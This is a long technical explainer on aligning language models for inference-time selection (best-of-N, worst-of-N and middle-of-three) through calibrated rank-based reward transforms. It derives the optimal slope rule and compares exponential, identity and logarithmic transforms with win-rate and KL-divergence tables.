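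About 1% of the reference policy's own responses saturate by beating all 100 stored scores, since the new response and the 100 stored ones are equally likely to score highest. After exact training on u with β = 0.1, about 9% of the policy's responses do so. If we then draw 32 responses and keep the best, it beats all 100 stored scores about 76% of the time. Most of the responses that users would see are therefore in a range where the training reward was flat.

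The loss from saturation depends on the transform. The function e^(10u) rises by only about 10% between the 99th percentile and the top, so a policy trained with it for best-of-4 loses little. A transform for a larger N has to be steeper near the top, so saturation removes more of its rise.

Storing more scores, with K = 1,000, reduces the share of selected responses that saturate in the example from 76% to about 24%, but requires ten times as much sampling. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre suggest training in several rounds instead, using the latest policy as the new reference each time, so that new reference scores cover the range the policy has reached. But this also changes the policy that the KL penalty and the win rate refer to, so the policy can drift far from the original model even if the penalty in each round is small.

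### Scores with few values

If a score can take only a few values, the calibrated reward cannot be uniformly distributed. Suppose a checker marks answers right or wrong, and the reference policy is right with probability p. A right answer beats all the wrong ones and ties with the other right ones, so its calibrated reward is 1 − p/2. A wrong answer gets (1−p)/2. The difference is ½ whether the prompt is easy or hard.

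The calibrated reward depends on how ties are counted. QRPO counts a tie as a full win, which makes no difference for continuous scores. For right-or-wrong scores, it gives 1 to a right answer and 1 − p to a wrong one, where p is the fraction of the reference policy's answers to that prompt that are right. The reward for a right answer would therefore be only 0.05 higher than for a wrong one on a prompt that the reference policy solves 5% of the time, but 0.95 higher on a prompt that it solves 95% of the time. Training would concentrate on problems that the model can already solve.

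A transform changes the balance between prompts again. With ties counted as half and Φ(u) = e^(10u), the difference in reward between right and wrong answers is 55 times as large when p = 0.1 as when p = 0.9. Favouring hard prompts is the right direction for best-of-N, but there is no reason to expect the factor to be the right size, because the calculations behind the transform assume uniform ranks. For pass@k, the 2026 paper by Matrenok and colleagues gives the exact weights, which depend only on p, k and β, so developers need to estimate only p for each prompt from the reference samples.

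The QRPO paper mostly avoids the problem by choosing a finer score. On LeetCode, the reward is the share of tests a program passes rather than whether it passes them all, and the median problem has about 100 tests. This also prevents one badly specified test from turning a nearly perfect program into a failure. For scores with fewer than about ten values, the paper recommends counting how often the reference policy gets each value and computing the sum in the closed-form solution separately for each prompt.

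Ties can occur with a continuous reward model too. If the reference policy answers a question with the single word "Paris" 60% of the time, all those answers have the same score and rank, so the ranks on that prompt are far from uniform.

### Normalising within a group

GRPO also puts scores from different prompts on a common scale, but does so during training. For each prompt, the current policy produces a group of responses. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation (*Part I*, 2025, a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning). The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability.

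This removes differences in the average and spread of scores between prompts, but it keeps the relative size of the gaps within a group. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the best one scores 10 instead, they become −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70. The second-best response now has a negative advantage, although its score and rank haven't changed. Calibration against stored reference scores would not change its reward.

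Dividing by the standard deviation discards more information in small groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, only the sign of the difference between their scores survives. For right-or-wrong scores, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), where p is now the share of right answers in the group. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the standard deviation is smallest when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If one answer in eight is right, dividing by it triples that answer's advantage, to about 2.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the group provides no signal. GRPO with this division therefore gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts, if the group contains both right and wrong answers.

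Some methods use ranks or quantiles within the group. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) replaces the average with a chosen quantile of the group's scores. For right-or-wrong scores, this quantile is either 0 or 1, so only the right answers affect training on hard prompts and only the wrong ones do on easy prompts. For best-of-N, *Compute Aligned Training* estimates each response's rank among the current policy's responses, which determines whether selection will keep it.

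A group of responses sampled from the current policy improves as the policy does, so comparing responses within the group stays informative even after the policy outscores the reference responses. However, training must generate a group for every prompt at every step, whereas a policy trained on stored reference scores can learn from one response at a time.

Balashankar and colleagues compared the two approaches using 100 responses per prompt for each and found similar standard win rates. However, they drew all of GRPO's groups from a fixed policy and trained for only two epochs. The comparison suggests that stored ranks can replace group normalisation when the samples come from a fixed policy, but it doesn't test GRPO with groups that improve during training.

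## Deriving the transform from the selection rule

Once every response has a rank between 0 and 1, developers can use a single function of that rank, Φ, instead of finding a reward for each response separately. If the selection rule uses only ranks, the same Φ works for every prompt, reward model and reference policy, and developers can calculate it from the selection rule and the penalty strength β.

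### Selection rules that depend only on rank

Balashankar and colleagues consider selection rules of the form

T(π)(y) ∝ π(y)·g(c(y))

where g is a fixed function and c(y) is, as before, the share of the policy's own responses that y outscores. They call these rules calibrated. Under such a rule, two responses with the same rank gain or lose probability by the same factor, whatever their wording or raw scores.

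Dividing g by its integral gives the selection density h, a probability density on [0, 1] that describes where the selected response ranks among samples from the same policy. Plain sampling has h(u) = 1, and best-of-N has h(u) = N·u^(N−1). For worst-of-N, the other N − 1 samples must all score higher than the selected one, so h(u) = N·(1−u)^(N−1).

Other positions in the order have known densities too. If a program draws k samples and returns the jth lowest, the rank of the returned response follows a Beta distribution with parameters j and k + 1 − j. *OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to connect training on medians, trimmed means and averages of the top few rewards. A rule can also mix positions. For example, a program that draws four samples and returns one of the best two at random has h(u) = 6u² − 4u³.

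### One calculation for every model

Theorem 2 of InfAlign applies when the selection rule uses only the ranking of the responses' scores, and those scores are continuous with no ties. Under these conditions, the inference-time win rate and the KL divergence after exact training on Φ(u) do not depend on the reward model or the reference policy.

The reason is that, as noted earlier, the trained policy's ranks have the same density for every model:

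f(u) = exp(Φ(u)/β) / ∫₀¹ exp(Φ(v)/β) dv

Let F(u) be the integral of f from 0 to u, which is the share of the trained policy's responses that rank below u on the reference policy's scale. A response with reference rank u therefore has rank F(u) among the trained policy's responses, and selection multiplies its density by h(F(u)). For the reference policy, the two ranks are the same, so its selected response has density h(u).

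Theorem 3 gives the resulting formulas:

win rate after best-of-N = 1 − N·∫₀¹ F(u)^N·u^(N−1) du

win rate after worst-of-N = N·∫₀¹ (1−F(u))^N·(1−u)^(N−1) du

KL divergence = (1/β)·∫₀¹ Φ(u)·f(u) du − log ∫₀¹ exp(Φ(u)/β) du

The last expression is the average of log f(u) over the trained policy's ranks. Computing it from ranks is exact, because the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a response depends only on the response's rank.

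Training on log u with β = 1/3 reproduces best-of-4 sampling, so F(u) = u⁴. The first formula then gives a win rate of 1 − 1/5, or 80%, for every N, because the best of N samples from this policy is as good as the best of 4N reference samples, and the opponent has only N. The same policy wins 95% of comparisons under worst-of-4 selection. These results hold for any language model with continuous scores, so developers can compare transforms by evaluating a few integrals, without training a model for each one.

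### The slope rule

We can now find the best transform for any rank-only rule. Let H(x) be the integral of h from 0 to x. The trained policy's selected response has a reference rank below u with probability H(F(u)), and the opponent's selected response has density h(u) at u. The trained policy loses when its response ranks lower, so its win rate is

W = 1 − ∫₀¹ H(F(u))·h(u) du

Suppose we move a small amount of probability, ε, from rank a to a higher rank b. Between a and b, F falls by ε, so H(F(u)) falls by about ε·h(F(u)). Outside that range, nothing changes. The win rate therefore rises by

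ε·∫ₐᵇ h(F(u))·h(u) du

The same move changes the KL divergence by ε·(log f(b) − log f(a)). At an optimum, a small move in either direction cannot help, so the gain in win rate must equal β times the change in divergence. Since β·log f(u) is Φ(u) plus a constant, the integral of h(F(u))·h(u) from a to b must equal Φ(b) − Φ(a). This holds for every pair of ranks, so

Φ′(u) = h(F(u))·h(u)

Balashankar and colleagues state this result only for best-of-N and worst-of-N. The general slope rule follows from their Theorem 1, in which the reward equals the derivative of the win rate, and from the full version of Theorem 2 in their appendix.

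Raising a sample past rank u changes the result only if selection keeps that sample and the opponent's selected response is close to u. The first factor, h(F(u)), measures how likely selection is to keep the sample, and the second, h(u), measures how likely the opponent's selected response is to be near u. Under best-of-4, for a policy still close to the reference, the product is 8.5 at the 90th percentile and 0.25 at the median, so the same small improvement is worth 34 times as much at the 90th percentile as at the median.

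The rule fixes only the slope of Φ, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy. The best transform depends on β, because a weaker penalty lets the policy improve more, which changes F and therefore the slope.

Changing the opponent changes only the second factor. Matrenok and colleagues study the average rank of the best of k samples, which equals the win rate of the selected response against a single reference sample. That sample is equally likely to have any rank, so the second factor is 1 and the slope is k·F(u)^(k−1).

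### Best-of-N and worst-of-N

Substituting the selection densities into the slope rule gives

Φ′(u) = N²·(u·F(u))^(N−1) for best-of-N

Φ′(u) = N²·((1−u)·(1−F(u)))^(N−1) for worst-of-N

If we set Φ(1) = 0 and integrate down from the top, we get Corollary 2 of the InfAlign work:

best-of-N: Φ(u) = −N²·∫ᵤ¹ F(v)^(N−1)·v^(N−1) dv

worst-of-N: Φ(u) = −N²·∫ᵤ¹ (1−F(v))^(N−1)·(1−v)^(N−1) dv

In both cases, f(u) must also be proportional to exp(Φ(u)/β). For N = 1, both formulas reduce to u − 1, and training on u − 1 is equivalent to training on the calibrated reward itself.

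Balashankar and colleagues prove the corollary with a toy language model whose responses are numbers between 0 and 1. The reference policy draws the numbers uniformly, and the reward of each number is the number itself. They apply Theorem 1 to this toy model, then use Theorem 2 to extend the result to every continuous model.

The equations are still circular, because computing Φ requires F and computing F requires Φ. InfAlign solves them by the iteration described earlier, computing Φ from a guess for F, then a new F from Φ, and repeating until the curves stop changing. It calls the resulting transforms bon_fp and won_fp, where "fp" stands for fixed point. Each step needs only integrals from 0 to 1, rather than a sum over every possible response. But the calculation gives a table of values instead of a formula, and developers must repeat it for each N and β.

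### Small departures from the reference policy

A simple formula does exist when β is large. The trained policy then stays close to the reference policy, so F(u) is close to u and the slope rule becomes

Φ′(u) = h(u)²

For plain sampling, this gives Φ(u) = u. For best-of-N, the slope is N²·u^(2N−2), so

Φ(u) = (N²/(2N−1))·u^(2N−1)

For worst-of-N, the slope is N²·(1−u)^(2N−2), so

Φ(u) = −(N²/(2N−1))·(1−u)^(2N−1)

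With N = 4, the best-of-N transform is (16/7)·u⁷. It rises by 0.02 from the bottom to the median and by 2.27 from the median to the top. The worst-of-4 transform is its mirror image, so nearly all of its rise is below the median. The first step of the iteration also produces these transforms if it starts from the reference policy, where F(u) = u.

In this limit, we can also calculate how much we lose by ignoring selection. For small departures, the gain in win rate at a given divergence is proportional to the correlation between the function we train on and the ideal transform, measured over uniform ranks. The correlation between u and the best-of-N transform is √(3(4N−1))/(2N+1). Training on u therefore achieves 92% of the possible gain for best-of-2, 75% for best-of-4 and 30% for best-of-32.

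For larger departures, the optimal best-of-N transform is flatter overall than the small-departure formula gives, and a larger share of its rise comes near the top. An increasing transform moves probability upwards, which makes F(u) smaller than u. This reduces every slope, but proportionally more in the middle of the range than at the top, where F(u) is still close to 1.

For worst-of-N, the slopes grow instead. As the policy improves, 1 − F(u) rises, so a remaining bad response is more likely to be the worst of the N and decide the comparison.

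### The middle of three samples

The slope rule also gives transforms for rules that the InfAlign work doesn't cover. Suppose a program draws three responses, ranks them and returns the middle one. A developer might do this to avoid both poor responses and responses with suspiciously high scores. The Beta formula gives h(u) = 6u(1−u), and the slope of the optimal transform is

Φ′(u) = 36·u·(1−u)·F(u)·(1−F(u))

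For small departures, this becomes 36·u²·(1−u)², which integrates to

Φ(u) = 12u³ − 18u⁴ + 7.2u⁵

This S-shaped curve is almost flat at both ends and steepest at the median, with 79% of its rise between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Improving a response from the 90th to the 99th percentile adds almost no reward, because the middle of three samples is rarely that good.

The steep part moves up as the policy improves. If training makes each sample as good as the best of two reference samples, so that F(u) = u², the slope is greatest at about the 63rd percentile. This point lies between the trained policy's median sample, which is at the 71st percentile, and the opponent's selected response, which is still most likely to be near the 50th.

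| Selection rule | Selection density h(u) | Slope of the optimal transform | Transform for small departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1 | 1 | u |
| Best-of-N | N·u^(N−1) | N²·(u·F(u))^(N−1) | (N²/(2N−1))·u^(2N−1) |
| Worst-of-N | N·(1−u)^(N−1) | N²·((1−u)·(1−F(u)))^(N−1) | −(N²/(2N−1))·(1−u)^(2N−1) |
| Middle of three | 6u(1−u) | 36·u(1−u)·F(u)(1−F(u)) | 12u³ − 18u⁴ + 7.2u⁵ |

### When the solution is the best one

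The slope rule comes from checking small changes to the policy, so a policy that satisfies it may be only a local optimum. For best-of-N, Takakura and colleagues proved that the objective is concave, so any local optimum is also a global one.

To see why, suppose we mix two policies in equal shares, so that the mixture's F is the average of their two curves. If h increases with rank, H is convex, so H at the average of two values is no larger than the average of H at those values. The win rate subtracts an integral of H(F(u)), so the mixture wins at least as often as the two policies do on average. The win rate is therefore concave in the policy. The KL divergence is strictly convex, so subtracting it makes the whole objective strictly concave, and the objective can have only one optimum. This argument covers best-of-N and the rule that returns one of the best two of four, because both densities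 increase with rank.

Matrenok and colleagues prove that, for any concave reward term with a KL penalty, a policy π* that satisfies the optimality condition is the unique optimum. They also show that any other policy π scores at least β·KL(π ‖ π*) lower than π*.

For worst-of-N, h decreases with rank, so H is concave and the win rate is convex in the policy. Only the KL penalty can then make the objective concave, and a weak penalty may not be enough. For worst-of-2, we can compare the reference policy with two others. One has F(u) = u + ε·sin(πu) and gives more bad responses than the reference policy, while the other has F(u) = u − ε·sin(πu) and gives more good ones. An equal mixture of the two is exactly the reference policy.

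On average, the two policies have a win rate ε²/2 higher than the reference policy's, and for small ε their penalty is about β·π²·ε²/4. If β is below 2/π² (about 0.20), they therefore score better on average than their mixture, so the objective is not concave.

The worst-of-N equations still have only one solution when scores are continuous. If we measure ranks from the top, with s = 1 − u and G(s) = 1 − F(1−s), stretching the two axes by related amounts turns any solution of the equation for G into any other. Only one of these solutions satisfies G(1) = 1, as a probability distribution requires. The earlier worst-of-4 example with only two possible responses had several solutions, but in that example at least half of the reference policy's responses shared a score.

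### Solving the equations

The iteration can fail to find the solution even when there is only one. With a weak penalty, it can cycle forever, as it did in the two-response example.

The same thing happens with continuous scores for N = 4 and β = 0.1. If the iteration starts from the reference policy, the first transform is (16/7)·u⁷, and the resulting policy has about three quarters of its responses in the top 1%. F is then close to zero at nearly every rank, so the second transform is almost flat, the next policy is almost identical to the reference policy, and the cycle repeats.

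As before, smaller steps can prevent this. Chen, Ren and Wang (2022), in *Entropic Fictitious Play for Mean Field Optimization Problem*, analysed a similar procedure for training two-layer neural networks, in which the current distribution moves part of the way towards the newly computed one. They proved that, for convex objectives under some smoothness conditions, the gap to the best possible value shrinks exponentially when the distribution moves continuously in this way. Their theorem doesn't cover replacing the whole distribution at each step, which corresponds to a step size of 1.

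Matrenok and colleagues describe a method that needs no iteration between Φ and F. They use it for raw scores, but it also works for the best-of-N transform. One guesses the density f at the lowest rank and works upwards. The slope at each rank depends only on u and F(u), which are already known at that point. A larger initial guess always gives a larger F(1), so it is easy to find the guess that gives F(1) = 1 by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible guesses.

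For N = 4 and β = 0.1, this method gives an initial density of about 0.43. The optimal policy puts about 45% of its samples in the top 5% of the reference policy's range and 22% below the median. Training on u with the same β leaves 0.7% below the median. The policy trained for best-of-4 keeps more poor samples because removing them would increase the divergence, and selection discards most of them anyway. After best-of-4, it wins about 93% of comparisons at a divergence of 0.9 nats, while the policy trained on u wins 91% at 1.3 nats.

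This solution resembles policy B from the earlier comparison, which was excellent 30% of the time and otherwise matched the reference policy. It is also far from the small-departure limit. At the 90th percentile, the optimal slope is about 1.1, while the small-departure formula gives 8.5.

Against a single reference sample, we can derive the explicit solution of Matrenok and colleagues directly. With slope N·F(u)^(N−1), the rate at which f changes as F increases is N·F^(N−1)/β, which depends only on F. Integrating gives

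f(u) = C + F(u)^N/β

where the constant C depends only on N and β. For N = 4 and β = 0.1, C is about 0.51, so the density rises from 0.51 at the lowest rank to 10.5 at the highest. Against the best of four reference samples, it rises from 0.43 to more than 30. The stronger opponent therefore pushes the policy to concentrate much more on the very best responses. The explicit solution doesn't extend to this case, because the slope then depends on u as well as F(u).

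### Where the theory stops

The derivation assumes continuous scores. With many ties, the win rate and divergence also depend on the size of the ties.

The earlier two-response example shows how large the error can be. Right answers there have a calibrated reward of 0.95 and wrong answers 0.45. Training on the continuous best-of-4 transform with β = 0.1 raises the single-sample success rate to about 42%, compared with 52% at the exact optimum. After best-of-4 selection, the success rates are 89% and 95%, respectively. Matrenok and colleagues also apply their continuous formula to a score with ties, the share of software tests that a program passes, and describe this as an approximation.

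Some selection rules use more than the policy's own ranks. Takakura and colleagues describe soft best-of-N, which approximately samples responses in proportion to π(y)·exp(r(y)/τ), with temperature τ. Stretching the gaps between scores changes which responses this rule favours, even if the scores stay in the same order.

Balashankar and colleagues consider the rewind-and-repeat rule, which draws responses one at a time, up to a limit of 32, until one reaches the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores. Because the threshold is a reference rank, we can still analyse the rule on the interval from 0 to 1. But the threshold's rank among the policy's own responses changes as the policy improves, so no fixed density h describes the rule and the slope rule doesn't apply.

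Majority voting depends on the content of the responses. It samples several responses and returns the most common answer (*Best-of-Majority*, 2025). *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this works when a response can be split into reasoning and a final answer.

Suppose two policies are each right 40% of the time, and a checker gives every wrong answer the same low score. One policy spreads its mistakes over many different answers, so with enough samples the right answer gets the most votes. The other always makes the same mistake, so that wrong answer gets about 60% of the votes and becomes more likely to win as more samples are drawn. The two policies have identical distributions of ranks, so no function of rank can distinguish them. Theorem 1 can still describe the optimal reward for a voting rule, but that reward must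 depend on the answers themselves.

The theory also assumes that the same scorer selects the response and judges the winner. If one scorer selects and another judges, the result depends on how their rankings are related, which can vary with the prompt and the model. If the rankings are unrelated, the judge would rate best-of-N no better than plain sampling, however large N is.

Switching from one scorer to another changes a distribution's win rate against a single reference sample by at most M·d. Here d is the share of pairs of reference responses on which the two scorers disagree, and the distribution makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. For best-of-4 from the reference policy, M is 4, so a disagreement on 10% of pairs could change the win rate by up to 40 percentage points. Sriraman and Block use a similar lemma to relate win rates under a learned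 reward to win rates under the true one.

Finally, a model may serve users who select by different criteria. Takakura and colleagues note that the InfAlign transforms work only when the selection rule is of the best-of-N type, the objective is a win rate against the reference policy, and there is a single reward. (The middle-of-three example shows that the slope rule covers somewhat more selection rules.) In their example of what a single reward misses, responses are numbers from 0 to 1, and one user prefers numbers near 0 while another prefers numbers near 1. Training on the average of the two rewards, without a KL penalty, gives a model that always answers 0.5. If each user draws two responses and keeps the one they prefer, the best model spreads its answers uniformly from 0 to 1. No single ranking of the responses leads to that policy, because the two users rank them in opposite orders.

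## Choosing a transform and its strength

The slope rule gives the best transform for a specific N and β, but only as a table of values, and developers rarely know both numbers exactly. A simpler function often works nearly as well.

### Four candidates

The identity, Φ(u) = u, pays the same for every percentile gained. Gui and colleagues proved that it gives the highest possible standard win rate at each level of divergence. With c = 1/β, their formulas are

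standard win rate = e^c/(e^c − 1) − 1/c

KL divergence = c·(standard win rate) − log((e^c − 1)/c)

The logarithm, Φ(u) = log u, rewards improvement most at the lowest percentiles. Moving a response from the 1st to the 2nd percentile raises its reward by log 2, as much as moving it from the median to the top. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that this reward discourages bad responses more than it encourages good ones.

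Exact training on log u gives F(u) = u^M, with M = 1 + 1/β, so the trained policy matches the best of M reference samples. (M doesn't have to be a whole number.) The 80% win rate found earlier for M = 4 is one case of a general result for the win rate after best-of-N:

1 − N·∫₀¹ u^(MN)·u^(N−1) du = 1 − N/(MN + N) = M/(M + 1)

N cancels, so selection neither helps nor hurts this policy relative to the reference policy.

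Balashankar and colleagues use an exponential family in their experiments:

Φ(u) = sign(t)·e^(tu)

With t = 10, half of the function's rise lies above the 93rd percentile. With t = −10, the function is −e^(−10u), and half of its rise lies below the 7th percentile. The leading minus sign keeps the function increasing, so better responses still get higher rewards.

The last candidate is the fixed-point transform, the exact solution of the slope rule. For best-of-N, no other transform can perform better at the same divergence.

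### Best-of-4 at equal divergence

The same β means different things for different transforms, so a fair comparison adjusts β until every policy has the same KL divergence. Here that is 0.636 nats, the divergence of a best-of-4 policy from the policy it samples:

| Transform | Standard win rate | Win rate after best-of-4 | Responses below the reference median | Responses in the reference policy's top 5% |
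|---|---|---|---|---|
| log u | 80.0% | 80.0% | 6% | 19% |
| u | 80.4% | 82.6% | 8% | 22% |
| e^(10u) | 74.0% | 89.6% | 23% | 38% |
| Fixed point for best-of-4 | 72.5% | 89.9% | 25% | 38% |

The logarithm uses its divergence from the reference model to remove poor responses, leaving only 6% of responses below the reference median, but best-of-4 would have discarded most of the poor responses anyway. The identity raises the probability of the best responses slightly more. For a single sample, the two have almost equal win rates. This matches the general result from Gui and colleagues that a best-of-n policy's standard win rate is never more than one percentage point below the optimum.

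With the exponential transform, nearly a quarter of the policy's responses stay below the median. Leaving them there requires less divergence, which allows the policy to place 38% of its responses in the top 5%. Four samples from this policy include at least one top-5% response 85% of the time, compared with 63% for the identity, 56% for the logarithm and 19% for the reference policy. This explains the exponential's seven-point lead over the identity after selection.

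The e^(10u) policy does worse, however, when a user sees only one response. That response wins 74% of the time, over six points less often than with the identity. The e^(10u) policy's responses also vary more in quality than the identity's. Their lower quartile is at the 54th percentile of the reference policy's range, compared with the 72nd for the identity. Their upper quartile is at about the 97th, compared with the 94th.

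The simple formula e^(10u) is good enough for this N and this divergence. The fixed-point transform gains only 0.3 points over it after selection and loses another 1.5 points for a single sample. Balashankar and colleagues also judge from their curves that e^(10u) is almost as good as the fixed point for best-of-4.

### Worst-of-4 at equal divergence

For worst-of-4, the comparison below uses a divergence of 0.193 nats, which the logarithm reaches with M = 2:

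| Transform | Standard win rate | Win rate after worst-of-4 | Win rate after best-of-4 | Responses in the reference policy's bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(10u) | 62.9% | 60.0% | 76.8% | 7.0% |
| u | 67.6% | 75.1% | 70.7% | 2.9% |
| log u | 66.7% | 80.2% | 66.7% | 1.0% |
| −e^(−10u) | 63.0% | 81.9% | 59.3% | 0.1% |
| Fixed point for worst-of-4 | 63.8% | 82.2% | 60.0% | 0.4% |

The order of the simple transforms reverses because a single bad response among the four samples now determines the result. The chance that four samples include at least one from the bottom tenth is 34% for the reference policy, 11% for the identity, 4% for the logarithm and 0.4% for −e^(−10u).

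The logarithm does well here because it penalises the lowest ranks heavily. It is only a point worse than the identity on a single sample, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants some protection but cares mainly about ordinary use. The negative exponential adds less than two points of protection beyond that and lowers the standard win rate by almost four points.

−e^(−10u) has this drawback because it is almost flat above the 50th percentile, so the policy keeps the reference policy's relative preferences among good and excellent responses. The policy puts 14% of its responses in the top tenth, compared with 23% for the identity. The fixed point leaves a few more responses in the bottom tenth than −e^(−10u) does but wins slightly more often, because the divergence needed to remove the last of them raises the win rate more when used elsewhere.

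### Setting t

Balashankar and colleagues choose t by plotting win rate against divergence for several values of t, using the integrals rather than trained models. They use t = 5 for best-of-2 and t = 10 for best-of-4, and t = −5 and t = −10 for worst-of-2 and worst-of-4. A developer can do the same for any N by fixing a divergence, finding the β that produces it for each t, computing each win rate and keeping the t with the highest win rate.

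The slope rule explains why the best t increases with N. For best-of-N, the ideal slope is proportional to (u·F(u))^(N−1), so a larger N raises the exponent and makes the slope increase faster with u. The slope of e^(tu) is proportional to e^(tu). For a policy that has hardly moved, F(u) ≈ u, so with N = 4 the ideal slope at the top is about 64 times the slope at the median. The slope of e^(tu) grows by a factor of e^(t/2) over the same range, and matching the two gives t ≈ 8.3. With N = 2, the ratio is only about 4, which gives t ≈ 2.8.

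This matching uses only two points on the curve. For small divergences, a more careful criterion is the correlation between e^(tu) and the ideal transform. By this criterion, the best values of t are about 3, 8 and 64 for N = 2, 4 and 32. Unless N is very small, t = 2N is a good starting point.

A larger divergence budget also raises the best t, because the ideal slope becomes more concentrated near the top as the policy improves. At 0.636 nats, the ideal best-of-4 slope at the top is about 500 times the slope at the median, rather than 64 times, which corresponds to t = 12.4. At that divergence, e^(15u) wins 89.8% of comparisons after best-of-4, 0.2 points more than e^(10u). But its standard win rate is 71.5%, and a steeper function also needs more reference scores per prompt, so the gain is hardly worth it.

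For worst-of-N, the budget has the opposite effect, because the ideal slope decreases more gradually from the bottom as the policy improves. At 0.193 nats, the worst-of-4 slope at the bottom is about 22 times the slope at the median, compared with 64 times for a policy that has hardly moved. The best |t| therefore still grows with N but shrinks as the budget grows. The choice of |t| matters little in this example, where −e^(−5u) wins 81.8% of comparisons and −e^(−10u) wins 81.9%.

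### When N is unknown or varies

A developer may not control how many samples each customer draws, or may expect the number to change with the price of computation. For small divergences, the correlations show how much each transform loses when N turns out differently. Each entry is the share of the largest possible gain in win rate at that N:

| Transform | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
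| log u | 87% | 66% | 48% | 18% |
| u | 100% | 92% | 75% | 30% |
| e^(5u) | 86% | 99% | 98% | 53% |
| e^(10u) | 69% | 89% | 99% | 69% |

If N is between 1 and 4, e^(5u) is a safe choice because it loses at most 14% of the possible gain. The identity is equally safe at N = 1 or 2 but loses a quarter of the possible gain at N = 4. No transform in the table is good at both N = 1 and N = 32, because the gain comes from improvements in different parts of the range in those two cases.

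If the developer knows how often each N occurs, the slope rule can include this directly. The average win rate is a weighted sum of the win rates for each N, and so the best slope is the weighted sum of the slopes. If a share p_N of requests uses N samples on both sides,

Φ′(u) = Σ p_N·N²·(u·F(u))^(N−1)

For example, suppose half the requests use one sample and half use best-of-4. The slope is then ½ + 8·(u·F(u))³. The first term comes from the single-sample requests and keeps the reward rising across the whole range, while the second makes it steep at the top. For small divergences, this transform achieves 89% of the possible gain for single samples and 97% for best-of-4. The simple exponential e^(5u) achieves 86% and 98%, so using it again loses little.

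After training, developers can use one set of samples to find how the gain from training varies with N. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) compares the trained and reference models' scores at each quantile u, from the worst response (u = 0) to the best (u = 1), and averages the differences over prompts. It proves that weighting these differences by N·u^(N−1) and integrating over u gives the gain in average best-of-N score for any N.

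When both policies are trained at 0.636 nats, the e^(10u) policy's responses rank below the identity policy's up to about the 41st percentile and above them at higher percentiles. Best-of-N gives the upper quantiles more weight as N grows, so e^(10u) should overtake the identity at some N. By win rate, it is already ahead at N = 2, 83.3% to 81.9%. But the quantile formula measures average score rather than win rate, and for large N it relies on the highest quantiles, which a small sample estimates badly.

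### Users who keep the best and adversaries who keep the worst

The same model may serve customers who keep the best of N responses and face adversaries who keep the worst. Every increasing transform improves both outcomes to some extent because it shifts responses toward higher reward across the whole range. At 0.636 nats, the e^(10u) policy wins 70% of comparisons under worst-of-4, while the identity policy wins 92% and the logarithm policy 95%. A policy designed only for best-of-4 therefore gives up most of the protection that training could have provided.

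If a single scorer ranks responses for both purposes, we can again add the two slopes. With equal weights and N = 4, the sum is steep at both ends and nearly flat in the middle. For small divergences, the ideal transforms for best-of-4 and worst-of-4 have a correlation of 0.31, so training for one achieves only 31% of the possible gain on the other. Training on their sum achieves 81% of the possible gain on each.

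At N = 4, a compromise transform adds very little because the identity already achieves 75% of each gain. At N = 32, a compromise is much more useful because the sum achieves 72% of each gain, compared with 30% for the identity.

In practice the two groups usually care about different things. A customer might select by helpfulness, while an adversary looks for the most harmful response, and the two scores can rank the same responses in different orders. A function of one rank can't represent this. For small divergences, though, developers can calibrate each score separately and add the transformed rewards. With u_help and u_safe as the two ranks, N = 4 and equal weights, the reward is proportional to

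u_help^7 − (1 − u_safe)^7

The first term matters only for very helpful responses and the second only for very unsafe ones, so most responses get a reward close to zero. The formula is less reliable once the policy has moved far from its starting point, because the slope for each score then depends on how training has changed both distributions.

Takakura and colleagues handle several rules and scores without a fixed transform. They train one policy on a combined objective, which can be a weighted sum of the outcomes, the worst of them, or a smooth minimum:

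−(1/γ)·log Σ w_i·exp(−γR_i)

Here R_i is the average reward under the i-th selection rule and w_i is its weight. A small γ gives roughly the weighted average, and a large γ gives roughly the worst outcome. In the conflict between customers and adversaries, a large γ prevents training from producing a big gain for one group through a loss for the other. But the convergence proof doesn't cover worst-of-N.

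They also show how strongly the best policy can depend on N when users disagree. In their example, two users prefer opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 1. Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts a fraction y^α/(y^α + (1−y)^α) of its answers below y, where α = 1/(N−1). With N = 4, about a third of the answers are below 0.1 and another third are above 0.9. Each user can then find an answer close to their ideal, but would dislike many of the others.

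### The scale of β

The right β depends on the scale of the reward, which matters for exponentials because e^(10u) runs from 1 to about 22,000. To reach 0.636 nats with this reward, exact training needs β ≈ 6,400. Dividing the reward by e^10, so that it runs from almost 0 to 1, gives the same policy with β ≈ 0.29. The identity needs β ≈ 0.20 and the logarithm needs β ≈ 0.33.

Balashankar and colleagues vary β from 0.01 to 0.09 and define the exponential without any rescaling. The divergence that exact training would produce over that range depends enormously on the transform:

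| Reward | Divergence at β = 0.09 | Divergence at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| u | 1.4 nats | 3.6 nats |
| log u | 1.6 nats | 3.6 nats |
| e^(10u) | 13.7 nats | 15.9 nats |
| e^(10u) divided by e^10 | 3.5 nats | 5.9 nats |
| −e^(−10u) | 0.21 nats | 0.52 nats |

A divergence of 13.7 nats would mean that the policy gave only responses from roughly the top millionth of the reference policy's distribution. With 100 stored reference scores, the reward saturates long before that, and exact training would move nearly all the probability to responses that beat all 100. The divergence would then average about 5.2 nats for every β in the range, and varying β would barely change the policy.

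They use this range to trace how the win rate changes with divergence, so either their implementation rescaled the reward or their training stopped far short of the exact solution. Copying their values of β is therefore not a reliable way to repeat the experiment. It is safer to choose a target divergence, compute the corresponding β from the integrals, and adjust it during training until the measured divergence matches.

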